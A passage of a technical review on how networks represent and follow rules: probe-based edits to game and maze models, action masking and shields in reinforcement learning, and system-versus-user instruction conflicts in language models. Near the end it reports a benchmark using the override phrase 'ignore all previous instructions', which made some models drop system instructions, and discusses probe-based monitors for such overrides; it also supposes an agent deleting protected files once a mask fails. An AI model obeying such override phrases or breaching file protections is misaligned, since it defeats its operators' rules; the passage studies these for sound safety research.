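Two control experiments support the result for linear probes. In the first, a random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for a probe-based edit. The second added the activation from six tokens later in the same game. Changing one fact about the position mostly doesn't disrupt the model, but adding this activation did, even though it describes a real position. The model then gave only 62 per cent of its probability to moves legal in the later position and 55 per cent to moves legal in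 the current one.

A single edit can move more than one piece on the internal board. After White played e4 and Black replied d5, the model assigned a 75.8 per cent probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited the internal board, moving Black's pawns from d5 back to d7 and from e7 to e5. This left White's pawn on e4 with no legal move, and the model assigned a 76 per cent probability to moving the pawn on d2.

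The best layer to edit can differ from the layer where a probe reads the board most accurately. In the preprint of the same work, probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits work best between layers 3 and 7. Early layers haven't finished computing the board. By the late layers, the network may already have used it, which adds to the doubt about Balogh and Jelasity's last-layer probes.

In the preprint, edits worked worst when they removed a black queen from the first rank, especially from a1. Black's pawns become queens on that rank, which happens so rarely in the training data that it also accounts for most of the model's own illegal moves. So an edit that is accurate on average can fail in the unusual situations where a safeguard may be needed.

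Researchers can also try to change the internal board without a probe, by copying in activations from a different board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applies this method to language models trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) to play a game with X and O pieces. The researchers made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the location of one opposing piece and had different best moves. Without intervention, the model played the other board's best move in 10 pairs. When they copied in activations from the other board at layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66. But a layer this late may already encode the chosen move, so the copy may have transferred the decision rather than the board. In a separate test, pushing the activations along the direction that encoded whose turn it was did not control which move the model chose.

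### Openings and walls in mazes

A wall in a maze forbids a step, much as the rules of Othello forbid some moves. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text listed the pairs of neighbouring cells with an opening between them, then the start and the target, and the model had to write out the shortest path. As early as layer 2, linear probes could reconstruct the walls from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path.

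The models nevertheless produced paths that crossed walls. On one type of branching maze, 99.2 per cent of the best model's paths reached the target but only 84.0 per cent kept to the openings, so at least 15 per cent reached the target by crossing a wall. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5 per cent of these mazes but kept to the openings in only 37.5 per cent.

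The internal map may have lacked the walls that the models crossed, or it may have contained them while other signals made the step more likely. Training rewarded probability on the correct next cell, so it penalised a step through a wall no more than a legal step in the wrong direction.

That first study decoded the maze but did not show that the decoded walls guided the path, and attempts to edit the maze along the probes' directions had little success. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) traced how the map forms to find a better way to edit it. The study used two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text, while Terry used rotary encoding, which represents the distances between positions.

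In the text, each opening takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The attention part of each layer is made up of several heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens to read. In the first layer, all four of Terry's heads and three of Stan's eight read from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which are the two cells. These heads write this information into the semicolon's residual stream, where later layers can use it.

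Stan's attention heads divide this work. One mainly reads cells whose coordinates have an even sum, a second mainly reads those with an odd sum, and a third helps with both. Of any two neighbouring cells, one has an even sum and the other an odd sum, so together the heads can pick up both cells that an opening connects.

Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream just after the first layer. To find the features for an opening, they first compared mazes with and without it, but adding an opening can also change the solution, which alters unrelated features. Decision trees that predicted each opening from the features worked better. Terry had one feature for each opening, while Stan had two, one specific to the opening and one active at semicolons in general. Replacing a head's output with its average from mazes without the opening changed the features linked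 to that opening, which confirmed that the heads help build them.

Stan's two-part code may explain why editing with linear probes failed. A probe's direction for one opening would also contain some of the general semicolon feature, so moving activations along it would disturb the representation of every opening.

To add an opening, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tried 200 mazes for each feature and counted an edit as successful if the model's path fitted the altered maze. Adding openings worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35 per cent of additions succeeded and every removal failed.

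The evidence that openings are harder to remove than to add comes from Terry, because Stan's failures have another explanation. To test a removal, the researchers had to give the model a maze that listed an extra opening, which made the text longer than any Stan had seen in training. Stan couldn't solve such mazes even before the edit. It could sometimes use an extra opening that the researchers switched on internally, but it failed when the same opening appeared in the text.

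Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that an opening is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, the removal may have been incomplete. The text still named the two cells, so later layers could have recovered the opening from those tokens. When an opening is added, the text contains no statement that it is missing.

Adding an opening to a model's internal maze is easier than removing one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid an action. If other networks show the same pattern, it would be easier to make a model attempt an impossible step than to stop it from taking an available one. Adding a signal for "blocked" might then work better than deleting the signal for "open", provided that the network has learned a signal for "blocked". The maze texts list only openings, so these models may not have one.

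The board-game results suggest that the method of removal also matters. Nanda and colleagues erased discs by adding a direction for "empty", and this was more accurate than their edits to change a disc's owner. Davis and colleagues removed chess pieces with fair success by subtracting a vector of fixed length, which can push the signal past zero. Both methods do more than set a feature to zero. It is not known whether a stronger removal would close openings in Terry's mazes.

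### Trying to change a class of moves

The edits described so far change one fact in one position, but a prohibition usually covers many situations. Absolute pins in chess are a natural test because they restrict moves wherever they occur. A piece is absolutely pinned when moving it off a line would expose its own king to attack by a rook, bishop or queen, so the rules forbid that move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 case study, examines pins in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that chooses moves without searching ahead.

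A linear probe identified pins much better than several baselines, including one that used only the board layout and one that used an untrained model. The researchers then shifted the model's activations along the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin. The model estimates how good a position is by assigning it to one of a series of value ranges, and the shift often changed the assigned range.

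A placebo direction had an even larger effect on the value estimates. It represented an enemy rook, bishop or queen being lined up with the king, whether or not there was a pin. Both edits were the same size, and the two directions were almost at right angles, so the placebo was not just a copy of the pin direction. The large change in value estimates is therefore weak evidence that the network was responding to pins in particular. A random direction would have been too easy a control, since most random directions have little effect in such networks.

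The model's recommended move also rarely changed. A value estimate can cross into the next range while the same move remains the best, so an edit may change the estimate but have almost no effect on the move. As in the work of Davis and colleagues, the layer with the best probe was not the layer where edits had the most effect. The problem seen with the pin edits could also arise in safety research, where changing a model's predicted risk of an action could leave its choice of action unchanged.

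A cruder edit changed behaviour much more. *The king token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chess transformer with a separate token for each piece. In positions where king moves started with a probability above 10 per cent, dividing the king's token by 10 at the output of the last transformer block, just before the layer that scores the moves, generally reduced that probability to below 1 per cent. Dividing by 100 reduced it further, and setting the token to zero had little additional effect.

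The suppression failed when the king was in check and had to move, when the king was the player's only piece, and when castling was a very natural move. Castling often kept a probability above 20 or even 30 per cent. Because castling moves both the king and a rook, the researcher suggests that about half of the probability comes from the rook's token, which the edit leaves alone.

Softmax explains the first two kinds, because probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. Lowering a move's score therefore suppresses it only if another move scores high enough to replace it. Suppose a king move has a score of 8 and its only rival has a score of 6. Lowering the king move's score to 2 reduces its probability from about 88 to 2 per cent. If the rival is instead an illegal move with a score of −4, the same edit leaves the king move at 99.8 per cent.

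The failure is harmless in those chess positions because the king move is compulsory. It could do harm in an agent with a forbidden action if every permitted action looks useless for the task and has a very low score. Suppression would then be weakest when the agent has the strongest reason to break the rule. Training the agent so that stopping or asking for help always has a reasonable score would reduce the problem.

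Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, explain why another common edit can fail to change an action. They trained an agent to walk through a small grid in which two routes lead to the goal. To favour the upper route, an engineer might steer with the difference between the average activations on the two routes. But the agent's activations depend only on what it currently observes, so at the fork they are identical whichever way it then goes:

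h(upper) − h(lower) = h − h = 0

Any difference between the averages comes from later squares, so it encodes being on the upper route rather than choosing it. The probability of the upper route was 0.41 with this steering and 0.43 without it.

Their alternative asks how a small change in the activations at the fork would alter the probability of each action. The steering vector is the average of

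(G − b) × ∂ log π(a | o) / ∂h

over recorded steps, with an adjustment if another agent took them. Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the later reward for following the desired route, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. With this vector, the probability of the upper route rose to 0.82. Retraining the agent's weights achieved 0.86.

The same method worked on chess puzzles about forks, pins and skewers, which are standard tactics for winning material. Poupart and colleagues fitted one vector for each tactic from 40 puzzles. The vectors raised the probability of the correct move by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and their effects accumulated when the researchers applied all three. The vectors shift the model's preferences among valid moves without forbidding any of them. In the grid, nearly a fifth of the probability stayed on the route the researchers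 wanted to discourage.

### Changing the state or changing the rule

Since legality depends on both the board and the rules, it can be written as

legal(a) = R(s, a)

where s is the state of the board, a is the action and R is the rule. Editing the state replaces s with a false state and leaves R alone. Editing the rule replaces R, so that the same board allows different moves.

The successful edits in Othello, chess and mazes all change s, the represented board or maze. They show that the networks apply something like the rules to whatever board or maze their activations represent, including boards that no game could produce. The pin edits also target a fact about the position, but they have little effect on the move. Dividing the king's token doesn't cleanly change either s or the rules R, since it weakens one piece's contribution to the final scores. Poupart and colleagues' vectors change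 preferences.

Editing the internal board to forbid one move can also change which other moves the network proposes. In the Othello position after D3, turning D4 white on the internal board would stop White from playing C3, but it would also lead the network to propose D2, D6 and F4, which are all illegal on the real board. Marking C3 itself as holding a white disc would be better, because it leaves exactly E3 and C5. But to find that edit, an engineer has to compute the legal moves on each candidate board, and a program that can do this could simply mask C3.

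Singh and colleagues came closest to editing a rule in these games when they ablated rule-like neurons in OthelloGPT, but this only partly suppressed the targeted moves. Models trained on several rule sets may offer a cleaner target. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism that tracks which game is in progress, and changing which game it indicates might switch the model from one rule for valid moves to another. This would select a rule the model had already learned rather than add a new one. A test of this would also need games with different rules. Switching a model between Othello and Iago, one of Chawla and colleagues' variants, would change only the names of the moves, because Iago keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the tokens for the squares.

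Most prohibitions for software agents concern R. Suppose a user tells an agent to read an archive but never delete it. Editing the agent's activations to represent the archive as missing might prevent the deletion, but it would also leave the agent with no reason to open the archive. To follow the instruction, the agent must represent the archive correctly and treat deleting it as possible but forbidden.

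## Training agents with and without a list of valid actions

Unlike a network trained on game records, which sees a legal move at every step, a reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more probable. Most of its early attempts may be invalid, so engineers often block invalid actions with an action mask, a list of valid actions supplied from outside the network. But if the mask removes invalid actions at every step, the network may never learn which actions are valid.

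### How a mask changes the update

With a mask, the softmax formula becomes

p(a | s) = m(s, a) exp(z(a)) / Σ m(s, b) exp(z(b))

where m(s, a) is 1 if action a is valid in state s and 0 if it isn't. In practice, programs often replace the scores of invalid actions with a huge negative number before softmax, which has the same effect.

Engineers had already used masks in agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how masks affect learning. In its example, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four scores in proportion to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask excludes the third action, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the changes become +0.67, −0.33,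 0 and −0.33.

The third score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is still a correct update for improving the masked agent's rewards. But the network gets no feedback about an action in states where that action is invalid, so the action's score there depends on what the shared weights learned from other states.

### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in µRTS, a small strategy game. Each order has eight parts, including the square of the unit that should act. Usually only two units can take orders, so a random square holds one of them one time in eight on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the agents had to learn the other six parts, such as the direction of a move, without a mask.

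With the mask, the agents reached an average return (total reward per game) of 40 on every map. The researchers then took the mask away:

| Map | Return without the mask | Orders per game to an invalid square |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the two largest maps the agents wasted at least three-quarters of their orders. Agents trained with a penalty for invalid orders instead of a mask still did far worse, never averaging more than 1 on the three larger maps. Huang and Ontañón concluded that masked training produces some useful behaviour that remains after the mask is removed. That behaviour may not reflect knowledge of the rule, since rewards also raise the scores of squares where the agent's units usually stand.

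*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with twice as many training steps and got a worse result. Without the mask, agents trained in the standard way earned a little reward on the 4×4 map and none on the others. Agents trained with two other methods did much better, although they played under the same mask.

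In the first method, the agent chooses actions from the masked probabilities, but the update uses the unmasked ones. Hou and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to improving the masked agent's rewards while adjusting the total probability of invalid actions. Without the mask, these agents kept a return of roughly 30. The second method compares the unmasked probability of each chosen action with the masked probability at which the agent chose it. The two can only match once invalid actions have almost no probability, and agents trained this way did best without the mask. Performance without the mask depended mainly on whether the invalid actions' scores affected the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

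This also explains why MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, needs so little masking. MuZero plans by searching ahead with a learned model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero masks illegal moves only in the current position, not in the later positions it searches, because the network soon stops predicting moves that never occur in its training games. The network learns to match the move probabilities produced by the search, which are zero for illegal moves, so its loss covers every move, including illegal ones, as OthelloGPT's does.

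MuZero does not learn the rules perfectly this way. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded its searches in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and found that they included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game had ended. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level, perhaps because the mask at the current position prevents it from actually making an illegal move.

### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

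Training without a mask includes every invalid action in the loss, but it causes a problem that Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. In their example, an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so each update lowers its score. The network uses the same weights at the staircase, so the score falls there too, before the agent has ever reached it.

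Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that remains. They assume that the score of action a in state s is φ(s)·w(a), where φ(s) is the activation vector just before the scores and w(a) is a set of weights for that action. All n actions start with probability 1/n. Let s* be a state that the agent hasn't visited and where a is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, a is invalid and worse than the best valid action.
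- The activations at s* overlap with a weighted average of those in visited states, so that φ(s*)·E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)] is positive.

Here π(a | s) is the probability of a in state s, A(s, a) is how much better or worse a is than the agent's average action there, and E is the average over visited states. Each update lowers the score of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*)·E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

where η is the learning rate. If K is the sum of κ over all updates so far, then

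π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero. When one score falls, others rise, and the sum of exponentials in the softmax formula never drops below its starting value. The exponential for action a, however, is multiplied by e^(−K).

With 43 actions, the starting probability is 1/43, or about 0.023. If the cumulative suppression K reaches 5.5, e^(−K) is about 0.0041 and the bound is about 0.000095. At that probability, an agent would need to visit a staircase more than 10,000 times, on average, before it went down once.

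The suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe as exponential is exponential in K, but not necessarily in training time. The formula for κ contains the probability of a in the visited states, which also falls during training, so later updates tend to add less to K than early ones.

A common safeguard is to add a bonus, of strength β, for keeping the probabilities spread out. This guarantees a minimum probability of exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. One agent in the study used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Even if the largest reward were 1, its guaranteed minimum would be e^(−10,000), which is too small to offer practical protection.

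The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid at any moment. To descend, the agent must stand on a ladder after killing at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of training, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

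In Craftax, suppression mostly delayed learning. The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached ladders often enough to learn the value of descending. After a billion frames, the best unmasked agent had a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the same design with a mask.

### Predicting validity as a second task

To keep the steady training that a mask provides and still teach the network the rule, Zabounidis and colleagues added a second task. For each action, a small linear classifier reads the activations φ(s) and predicts if the action is valid. It works like a linear probe, except that its errors also change the weights of the network underneath. The total loss is

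L = L(rewards) + λ L(validity)

with λ set to 10 in the main experiments. The correct answers come from a program that applies the game's rules.

Most actions are invalid most of the time, so a classifier can score well by always predicting "invalid". Suppose descending is valid in one state in a thousand. A classifier that always predicts that descending is invalid is right about it 99.9 per cent of the time, but an agent that relied on this classifier could never leave the first floor. Errors on rarely valid actions matter most because the whole task may depend on a single chance to take one, whereas a mistake about stepping left usually does little harm.

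Zabounidis and colleagues tried two versions of the validity loss. The focal loss multiplies each term by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. An answer with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.0001, while one with p = 0.5 gets 0.25, so training concentrates on the difficult cases. But this loss treats all actions alike. The second version, the KL-balanced loss, also weights each action by how much a wrong mask would change the agent's behaviour:

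w(s, a) = π(a | s) × |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|

Here π_true is the probability under the true mask and π_pred is the probability under the predicted mask. If an agent on a ladder gives "descend" a probability of 0.6, wrongly masking that action counts several hundred times as much as wrongly masking one with a probability of 0.001.

This gives four kinds of training. The table shows average returns in Craftax over four runs of the strongest of three network designs:

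| Training | Return with the true mask | Return without the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

In the last column, the agents with validity classifiers use a mask built from their own predictions, and the agent trained without a mask uses none. The KL-balanced agent's return comes within 2 per cent of the unmasked agent's, but is 11 per cent lower than with the true mask. So without a true mask, validity prediction ends up with about the same return as unmasked training. But it avoids the long period of suppression and gives engineers predictions they can inspect and correct.

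Craftax deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the mask-only agent's collapse to its lack of a trained validity classifier. The test apparently applied a useless mask instead of letting the agent act on its own action scores. Without the mask, the agent might have done much better, since most invalid actions in Craftax just waste a turn. The µRTS experiments avoid this problem because the researchers removed the mask.

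The mask-only agent's probabilities before masking are better evidence. In states where descending was invalid, it gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, even though it had chosen a valid action 100 per cent of the time during training. Perfect compliance under outside enforcement is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the rule. To find out, an engineer has to check the scores before masking or test the agent without the mask.

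Zabounidis and colleagues also measured the correlation between the network's activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was invalid. It was about 0.8 with a mask alone and about 0.4 when the KL-balanced loss was added. The gap was smaller in a separate experiment on descending, where the correlation was about 0.75 to 0.85 with the mask alone and 0.65 to 0.7 with validity prediction. Training without a mask lowered the correlation for descending to about 0.3 without any validity labels. The researchers attributed this to the collapse in the action's probability.

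The information could still be present despite a correlation of 0.8, because two sets of activations can be very similar overall and still differ consistently along one direction, which is enough for a linear probe to tell them apart. Craftax also gives the network a description of the surrounding blocks, so the activations probably retain some trace of a ladder however the network is trained. Fitting a probe to the mask-only network after training would test this, but the study trained its classifiers alongside the agent.

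The classifiers seem to learn validity from the labels rather than from the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained them without a mask, they reached 99 per cent accuracy, the same as with one. The network only partly acts on these predictions by itself. With validity prediction, the agent gave "descend" less probability where it was invalid, but it got the return of 43.2 only when a program outside the network turned the predictions into a mask.

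### From impossible actions to unsafe ones

Zabounidis and colleagues count unsafe actions as invalid, so their classifiers learn the same label for moving into a wall and moving into lava. The results therefore don't show whether the network identifies unsafe actions as accurately as impossible ones.

The two kinds of error also differ in severity. Allowing the agent to craft a tool without materials wastes a turn, while allowing it to step into lava can kill it. The KL-balanced loss is a questionable choice for safety rules because it gives little weight to actions the agent is currently unlikely to take, and those probabilities may change in a new environment.

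A separate line of research studies shields, which are programs that use a model of the environment to block actions that are possible but too risky. A shield is often a mask. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state in advance, then supplies a mask at each training step.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested what agents learn under a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield blocked moves that risked a collision. In some runs it also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked move. One agent, whose rewards encouraged it to take risks, won this many of 1,000 games:

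| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. Without it, the agent that had crashed during training performed best. Penalizing agents for blocked moves narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers suggest that the gap remained because a penalty is given for a move that might lead to a collision later, while an agent trained without a shield learns from the collision itself.

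Removing the shield gradually can reduce the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) trained agents on six navigation tasks in which they saw only part of their surroundings. Some agents lost the shield suddenly after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. For others, the probability that the shield acted fell slowly from 1 to 0, so they occasionally took unsafe actions and experienced the results. After learning, the average number of violations was 1,023 for agents that never had a shield, 502 for those that lost it suddenly, 5 for those that lost it gradually and 0 for those that kept it.

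In these tasks, unlike in Snake, even a shield that disappeared suddenly was better than no shield. Rewards were rare, and many unshielded agents never learned the tasks. The shielded agents also kept training after they lost the shield, whereas those in Snake went straight to the test.

A more direct method is to use the safety label to train the scores that choose the action. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated point to reach goals on a plane with a circular danger zone in the middle. Their network estimates the chance that each action will lead to the goal, and they set the training target to zero for any action that would enter the zone. They also tried blocking such actions or replacing them with safe ones. With all such enforcement off, nearly every version of their method still went around the most dangerous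 part of the zone. Some older methods got worse at the task after training with blocked actions. But the zone never moved, so the agents could have learned to avoid one place without learning anything general about danger.

Policy rules are harder to teach in any of these ways. Zabounidis and colleagues had exact validity labels throughout training, and they expect noisy or incomplete labels to produce worse predictions. Their agents received symbolic descriptions instead of images and chose from a short list of separate actions, whereas a robot arm can move to any angle. Whether an action is permitted also depends on the instruction, so the network would need the instruction as an input too. Permission checks on tool calls could supply labels for the simpler rules.

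General knowledge of an environment doesn't seem to replace such labels. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what it would observe after each action in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. When the prompt listed the currently valid actions, the trained model succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts, and 19 per cent of its actions failed. Without the list, it succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, and 65 per cent of its actions failed. A model trained on mismatched observations predicted outcomes far less accurately, yet without the list it succeeded more often (15 per cent) and a smaller share of its actions failed (50 per cent). The list didn't block invalid actions, so removing it is only loosely comparable to removing a mask.

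The effect described by the suppression theorem may be reversed for forbidden actions, so that training raises their scores. The theorem's first condition is that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, but a forbidden action can be the most rewarding one available. Suppose an agent often earns rewards by deleting files that it is allowed to delete. Each success raises the score for deletion, and part of the increase carries over to protected files through shared weights. A mask during training would stop the agent from deleting protected files, but it would also prevent updates from lowering the score for deleting them. If the mask fails after training, the agent may strongly favour deleting those files.

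## Rules given in words: what language models and robots encode and what they obey

Language models usually get their rules as sentences in a prompt, unlike agents that train with a list of valid actions. The model has to work out what a rule requires and whether it outranks other instructions. Researchers have mostly studied how models rank instructions by using prompts in which the developer's system message contradicts the user message.

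### When the system and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on pairs of contradictory constraints that a program can check, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. The models followed a constraint given on its own 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When the system message contained one constraint and the user message the other, they followed the system message on average only 10 to 46 per cent of the time. They also strongly preferred certain constraints, and a model that prefers English will follow a request for English whether it comes from the system message or the user.

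Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, designed a benchmark to separate the two effects. It has 41 pairs of mutually exclusive constraints, such as a formal or a casual tone, emojis or no emojis, and JSON (a structured data format) or plain English. Eight models received each pair in four arrangements:

- The system message gives one constraint and the user gives only a task.
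- The user gives one constraint and there is no system message.
- The system message gives one constraint and the user gives the other.
- The user message gives both.

Each conflict was tested in both directions, so each constraint appeared in the system message half the time. With 50 tasks and 25 combinations of wording for the conflicts, there were 114,800 prompts per model. When given only one constraint, all eight models followed it at least 94 per cent of the time. When the system and user messages conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 per cent.

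The benchmark's main measure, the System Authority Delta, is

SAD = (share that follow the system in a conflict) − (share that follow the first instruction when both are in the user message)

Suppose a model follows the first of two user instructions 60 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent once that instruction moves to the system message. Its SAD is the second share minus the first, or −0.15, so the move made the model less likely to follow the instruction. Both shares are measured with plainly worded prompts.

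| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. Its prompt format has no separate system role, so the software pastes the system text into the user's turn. Its score should therefore be close to zero, and it is. The negative scores are harder to interpret because, when the instructions conflict, the user's instruction is next to the task and closer to the response. The Llama models may therefore favour it for its position rather than its source.

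The differences between models widened when the user's instruction began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. The two Llama models then followed the system's instruction in at most 2 per cent of cases. The three models with clearly positive scores showed no comparable drop.

### Reading which side will win

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 0.10 of conflicts, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues used it to test whether activations reveal the outcome in advance. They kept the responses that followed exactly one side, balanced the two groups, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then compared three kinds of linear probe. The simplest uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups, μ(system) − μ(user), and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Logistic regression reached 0.92. The best,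 at 0.97, was a corrected version of the difference:

θ = Σ⁻¹ (μ(system) − μ(user))

Here Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, so the correction gives less weight to noisy directions.

Some of this accuracy comes from the prompt itself. A classifier given only the pair of conflicting constraints, which side had which, and how each message was worded reached an accuracy of 0.80. The activations therefore add 17 percentage points, or about 85 per cent of the possible improvement by Garg's measure. Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, showed gains of 20 and 16 points over the same kind of baseline. Those results are weaker evidence of a signal that precedes the response, because the best readings came from tokens the models had generated. For gpt-oss it was the first token, and for Qwen it was the last, by which time the response is already in JSON or in plain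 English.

The probe predicts which instruction Llama will follow, because its labels record the instruction that Llama went on to follow. Accurately predicting that Llama will obey the user doesn't show that Llama represents the system's higher rank. A probe for rank would be easy to train but hard to interpret, because the input already contains markers that show who wrote each message.

A monitor could still use a forecast to halt the model whenever the user's instruction was about to override the system's. But the monitor would need to work on rules absent from its training data. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of constraint and tested them on others. Average accuracy was 0.50 on Qwen, the same as guessing, and 0.56 on gpt-oss. Even within a category, it was only 0.68 on Qwen and 0.65 on gpt-oss. The models may have a separate signal for each type of formatting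 decision instead of a general signal that the user's instruction is about to override the system's.

### Steering towards the system's instruction

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with four instruction conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Without steering, 13.2% of responses followed the system instruction. They fitted one logistic-regression probe per conflict at layer 12, averaged the four directions, and added the result to the activations as the model generated each response. At the best steering strength, compliance rose to 53.0%.

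None of the four directions did this alone. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance was between 0.11 and 0.26 with each direction and 0.395 with their average. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and keep what the conflicts share. The corrected difference in means, which separated the two outcomes best at that layer, raised compliance to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

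These scores exclude broken text, so they can look good even as the share of usable responses falls. One setting appeared to reach 0.276 until the researchers found that 98.3 per cent of its responses were repetition loops.

The results also differed greatly between conflicts. Steering achieved 0.85 when the system asked for plain English and the user for JSON, but almost nothing when the system asked for JSON and the user for plain English. The model would write plain English without any formatting instruction, so steering may have weakened the user's instruction without strengthening the system's. In the tense conflict, some steered responses switched to the future tense and told the user that saving money was hopeless. The checking program counted them as present tense because they contained few past-tense verbs. The jump to 0.530 shows that layer 12 affects how the model resolves these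 conflicts, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents the system's authority.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

The best direction for reading can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose that two features differ between responses that follow the system and responses that follow the user. The first differs by 4 on average and has a variance of 16, while the second differs by 1 and has a variance of 0.25. The difference in means points along (4, 1), mostly towards the first feature. The corrected probe divides each difference by the feature's variance and points along (0.25, 4), almost entirely towards the second. This direction is better for telling the groups apart because the second feature is more consistent. But steering along it makes a large change to a feature that normally changes little, and has little effect on the feature that normally changes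 most.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found such a gap in a model with 70 billion parameters. A linear probe distinguished moments when the model was about to write code from those when it was about to reason in words, with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering away from code along the probe's direction left average tool use at 1.235, while steering along the difference in means reduced it to 0.235. Steering along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels left it at 1.755.

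Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such gaps by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. Let r mark the tokens that express a concept with 1 and all others with 0. Let v be the steering direction, and let J describe how small changes in the activations change the token scores. Then the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

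σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the concept's tokens can gain probability in this context. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those tokens or others.

If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when q is 0.01 per cent, so the same push has about one-fiftieth of the effect on the unlikely concept. Even with stronger pushes, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the likeliest 2.5 per cent. This limit may be one reason why Llama didn't produce JSON against the user's wishes,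 since a reply in JSON has to begin with a bracket, to which the model may give a very low probability.

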